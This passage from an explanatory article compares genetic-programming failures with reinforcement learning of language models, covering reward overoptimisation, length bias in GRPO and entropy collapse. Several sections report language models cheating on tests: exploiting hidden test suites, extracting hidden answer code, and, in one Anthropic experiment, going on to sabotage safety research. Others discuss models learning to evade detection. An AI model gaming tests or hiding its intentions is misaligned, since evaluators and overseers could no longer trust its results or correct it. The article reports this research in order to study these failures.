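A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true quality peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same for both models. So the larger model did not exploit the proxy more, though the comparison covered only two sizes.

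In their reinforcement learning runs, penalizing distance from the original model did not improve true quality at a given distance. The penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings. Training a new reward model on fresh feedback may help more. If $k$ rounds share the total distance $d$ equally and the coefficients stay the same, their formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, but they did not test this prediction.

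The study leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want, because a reward model made all the choices. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the laws might not hold for models that can.

### What later work changed

The rise and fall also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits their results well, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, had a similar error, so the data support the general shape more than the exact formula.

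The fall is not inevitable either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies questions whose answers are either right or wrong, and derives four patterns, including steady improvement and reward hacking. Which pattern occurs depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate at the highest proxy scores.

Suppose half of all answers are right. Right answers have normally distributed proxy scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About 62% of answers that score above 1 are right, compared with exactly half of those above 2 and only about 6% of those above 4. Choosing the top-scoring answer usually helps in a small sample, but in a very large one it mostly finds wrong answers with extreme scores. If right answers had the wider spread instead, larger samples would keep helping.

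More data raises the peak only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits the highest true gain with $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. From the smallest M tested (600) to the largest (300,000), M increases 500-fold, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by only about 40%.

### Cheating on tests

The evolutionary anecdotes could not show how often exploits occur. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this rate in language models by giving them coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. For instance, the specification might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test expects 5 for 2 and 2. Any program that passes must violate the specification, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

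Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more. Part of that trend could reflect greater skill at cheating rather than a greater tendency to try, because failed attempts do not pass. The tasks are also artificial, and a model may treat the contradictory test as a correction to the specification.

Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its usual agent software.

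In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
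| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the publication of the report. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

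Reward hacking may also affect behaviour outside the task. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model with prior knowledge of possible hacks learned to use them in coding environments from Anthropic's own training. The model then also misbehaved in ways its training had not rewarded, including trying to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced this other misbehaviour, although the model still hacked. The researchers had deliberately made hacking likely, so the experiment shows that hacking can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

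### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

GP and reinforcement learning share the feature that matters most for exploits. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the change to the model's weights θ after it gives an answer y is proportional to

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y),$$

where R is the reward for the answer, b is a baseline such as the recent average, and $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of the answer. If R is above b, the answer becomes more likely, and otherwise less likely. The designer's intention appears nowhere in the formula except through R. As in GP, the method can only reinforce behaviour that has occurred at least once, and it does not need to know how the evaluator calculated the score.

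A single success, however, affects the two systems differently. A tournament can copy a winning program whole and leaves the other programs unchanged. A gradient step makes the rewarded answer only slightly more likely, but it does so by changing weights that the model also uses for other tasks. A GP run for a new task normally starts with new random programs, so an exploit from the last run cannot carry over. A trained model keeps its weights, which makes Anthropic's result possible.

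Language models also have more information about the evaluator than evolved programs do. An evolved multiplexer contains no description of its fitness function or of what the designer wants. A language model has learned from text about software tests, and its instructions usually describe the intended task. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model may therefore represent both what the designer wants and what the test rewards, and still choose what the test rewards. Unlike in classical GP, the designer can try to prevent this by telling the model not to exploit the tests, although the model may not obey.

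These differences support the view that the analogy misleads. If researchers think of reward hacking only as a search finding a loophole, they may look for bugs in the reward and overlook what the model has learned from exploiting them. Calling both cases "cheating" can cause the opposite mistake by implying that an evolved circuit knew what its designers wanted. In 2019, Lehman left open whether evolutionary methods, which do not follow gradients, raise different safety concerns from other machine learning methods.

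The analogy also doesn't help predict when a particular model will cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) argues that research on reward hacking still has no theory of when and why it happens. The paper borrows hypotheses from criminology, but stresses that it does not regard machines as offenders.

The evolved examples did, however, support a prediction that has held up fairly well. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as systems became more complex, and in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues warned that better algorithms could find loopholes that weaker ones miss. The ImpossibleBench results fit this prediction. Gao and colleagues' results for two language models do not, but those models optimised a learned score for text and had no test files to inspect or alter. The prediction was also broad and was based on more than the evolved examples.

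In an early example of evading detection, Ofria's organisms evolved to pass his screening test by not copying themselves during it, without any understanding of the test. METR now worries about the same problem in trained models. It was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and that OpenAI had avoided training against the text in which the model reasons before it answers, because such training could pressure a model to conceal its intentions. METR says it might become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection.

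## Longer answers and less variety in trained language models

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's answers longer, which looks like bloat, and less varied, which looks like premature convergence. Many processes can have these effects, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the causes are similar. GP's explanations and remedies are useful here only if they are.

### When the grader prefers length

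In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied how much of the resulting improvement came just from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical forums (Stack), and machine-generated comparisons of conversations (RLCD).

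To isolate the effect of length, they grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to a target.

| Data | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over the starting model, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
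|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The judges in these comparisons were language models, which may themselves favour long answers. But length alone did not determine their choices. On WebGPT and RLCD, they preferred the length-trained models to a system that picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, even though that system's answers were longer.

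Singhal and colleagues traced the longer answers mainly to the reward models, whose scores rose with length. This makes the growth reward hacking rather than bloat. Programs would also grow if a GP system gave a point for every node, and that growth could be explained without a theory of introns.

### A penalty spread over more tokens

Answers also grow when a program checks them and the reward depends only on correctness. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

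$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The advantage takes the place of R − b in the earlier formula for reinforcement learning. GRPO averages its effect over the answer's tokens, so each token gets $A_i$ divided by the answer's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this division introduces a length bias. Suppose a group has four answers, two right and two wrong. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1:

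| Answer | Length in tokens | Effect per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 |

Training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as much as each token of the short one. It also favours the short right answer over the long one. The model should therefore drift towards short right answers and long wrong ones.

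Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of an older algorithm, PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation from GRPO and called the result Dr. GRPO. In their experiments, answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but only under ordinary GRPO did they keep growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers to test questions much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same.

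This bias resembles the protection theory of bloat. Crossover makes one cut per child, so surplus code lowers the chance that the cut hits something important. Similarly, GRPO divides one penalty across all the tokens in an answer, so surplus tokens lower the penalty on each. Introns give no protection if mutation changes every node with the same probability, just as extra length gives none if every token receives the full penalty, as in Dr. GRPO.

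Unlike introns, which protect successful programs, GRPO's division by answer length protects failed answers. The extra tokens are also not necessarily inactive, since each token influences those that follow. A programmer can remove GRPO's bias by deleting the division, whereas protection in GP follows from how crossover works.

It is also unclear how much growth the bias causes. In the table, the effects on right and wrong answers cancel at both lengths. If long and short answers are equally likely to be right, the division mainly changes which answers are long, not how many. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly calls the effect in GRPO "not very significant" because right and wrong answers roughly balance, though it finds a stronger effect in a related algorithm, GSPO. However, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both right and wrong answers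 wrote more than models trained only on right ones, which supports the idea that wrong answers contribute to growth.

### Longer reasoning, and the cost of limiting it

Longer answers are bloat only if they don't improve results. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model first with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer and then with a limit of 16,000. Within 500 steps of the increase, the model's average answer grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 55% to 62%. Training continued during those steps, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole gain. The 8,000-token limit had initially lowered accuracy, which took one to two thousand steps to recover.

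*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes growth that looks more like bloat. During a long training run, answers suddenly became longer, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. Penalizing answers that did not end properly reduced length modestly. Earlier in the project, validation scores had improved while length stayed fairly constant, so better results do not always require longer answers.

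A direct length penalty works like parsimony pressure. Singhal and colleagues tried this version:

$$R' = R + \left(1-\frac{\text{length}}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here N is the desired maximum length and σ is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the reward, so each token lowers the reward by σ/N. On WebGPT and Stack, training with the penalty failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, the average answer length fell from 94 to 72 tokens, but the judges preferred answers trained with the penalty to those from ordinary training only 44% of the time.

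Changing the reward model's training data also had side effects. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy in predicting the preferred answer also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Covariant parsimony pressure has a similar problem in GP, where removing the part of fitness that size predicts can remove most of the useful information.

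Kadam suggests that reward models' tendency to score longer answers higher and the bias in GRPO may both contribute to verbose code, but knows of no study that directly measures whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

### Fewer kinds of answer

Researchers usually measure a model's variety by the entropy of its next token. They use the formula that Rosca applied to scores, but with the probabilities of the possible tokens. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.056. Training tends to lower entropy because it makes successful answers more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring, a pattern known as entropy collapse.

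Low entropy does no harm if the remaining answers are right. To find out whether a model has lost useful alternatives, researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A question that the model gets right 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@100 of 87%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each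 had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training questions solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

With enough attempts, a model can guess a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in one benchmark. The base model had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts at each one, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap.

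### Does training add anything new?

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ways of reasoning. That may be because the training was too short. *Scaling Up RL* trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours, with measures to preserve entropy. Pass@1 rose by 14.7% on mathematics and by 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains show that long training can keep improving single attempts, but not whether the trained model can solve problems that the original model could not solve in many attempts (large k).

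Some of the newest results support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems on which a model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. This was a fairly easy test, because 23.5% of the base model's individual samples on these problems were already correct. The paper also reports that longer training modestly improved reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a model with 1 billion parameters through 13 training checkpoints and found almost no change in how well its internal state distinguished correct reasoning from mistakes.

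Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give the strongest evidence on the other side. They tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost a larger number that it could solve before, so the total fell. A fall in pass@256 therefore does not prove that training taught the model nothing. (Failing 256 times does not prove that a problem was impossible, either. A model with a 0.1% success rate would do so 77% of the time.)

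Chen and colleagues also tested what causes the loss. If a model gets a question right once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is almost 1, so further training on that question can hardly raise it. When they trained only on questions with no right answer in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on questions that the model already answered well tended to lower pass@256.

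*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that learning hard problems can extend what a model solves but makes it forget easy ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that several model families improved on both pass@1 and pass@256 when a teacher guided them on problems near or beyond their limits. Some of the new ability presumably comes from the teacher. On this evidence, ordinary training mostly favours solutions the model could already produce but sometimes adds new ones.

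### Takeover inside one model

A model has no population, but its probabilities for different answers can change in the same way as the shares of different programs. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as a mixture of strategies, where $w_j$ is the probability of using strategy j and $f_j$ is its average success rate. In this idealised model, training for a time τ gives

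$$w_j(\tau) \propto w_j(0)\,e^{\tau f_j}.$$

Fitness-proportional selection without crossover or mutation has the same effect on programs with fitness $e^{f_j}$, because it multiplies each program's share by its fitness each generation.

Suppose strategy A solves 60% of questions, strategy B solves the other 40%, and the model starts by using each half the time. After training with τ = 20, it uses A 98.2% of the time:

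| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 59.6% |
| Pass@8 | 99.6% | 65.4% |

The model improves on single attempts by nearly abandoning the only strategy that works on 40% of the questions. Tournament selection similarly selected against the only program that solved one of the fitness cases. This can happen only if the model uses the same mixture of strategies for every question. Liu proves that if each question had its own independent policy and training followed the exact gradient, no question's success rate would fall. Real models fall between these two cases because they can adapt to each question but use the same weights for all of them.

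Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve. That conclusion rests on assumptions, including a fixed list of strategies, so it does not contradict Chen and colleagues' observation of new solutions.

Chance also contributes to the loss of variety. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that if 1% of a model's answers to a question are right, a group of eight contains no right answer 92% of the time. All eight rewards are then zero, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce, as when a GP search gets no guidance on a plateau. Meanwhile, training on other questions changes the shared weights and can make the right answer rarer still.

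### Remedies in common

Many of the remedies resemble those in GP. Stopping training early, for example, limits the total amount of selection. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, stopping after 5 passes through the data instead of 20 raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

Their main method gives the most weight to questions the model has not yet solved, much as implicit fitness sharing gives more credit for cases that few programs solve. The method raised pass@1 on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult problems, from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%. GRPO reached a higher pass@1, 39.6%. These experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

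Zhou's method keeps the trained model close to the base model on questions where right answers are rare. The frozen base model works somewhat like an archive, preserving behaviour that training might otherwise remove. In three training runs, the method improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with GRPO. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes methods that encourage rarely seen answers, which is close to fitness sharing and novelty search.

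Keeping the whole model close to a reference model has given mixed results. *Scaling Up RL* found that a small penalty for moving away from the reference helped, and its team periodically replaced the reference with a newer copy of the model "to avoid premature convergence". Yue and colleagues found that a larger penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. The two studies started from different kinds of model.

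*PAEC* (2026) argues that rewarding entropy at every token is an inefficient way to maintain variety in long answers. Its method rewards entropy only where the choice of token is likely to affect the reasoning that follows. Measures of variety in GP have the same problem when they count differences inside introns, which don't affect a program's behaviour.

| GP failure | Proposed counterpart | Same mechanism or only the same symptom | Strength of evidence |
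|---|---|---|---|
| Bloat | Longer answers that reward models prefer | Same symptom; the reward itself favours length | Strong in the 2023 experiments, on three datasets |
| Bloat through protection | Long wrong answers under GRPO | Partly the same mechanism, but it protects failures | The bias follows from the formula; its size is disputed |
| Bloat | Longer reasoning with higher accuracy | Not bloat, because results improve | Moderate; length and training changed together |
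| Premature convergence through takeover | Entropy collapse | Similar mechanism: success multiplies what is already common | Strong that it occurs; the exact match holds only in an idealised model |
| Loss of rare useful programs | Lower pass@k at large k | Partly the same; shared weights add another cause | Strong for the fall in models up to 32 billion parameters; disputed whether training also adds new abilities |
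| Evaluator exploits | Reward hacking | Same basic mechanism, but models also know about tests | Strong that it occurs; rates vary with the model and task |
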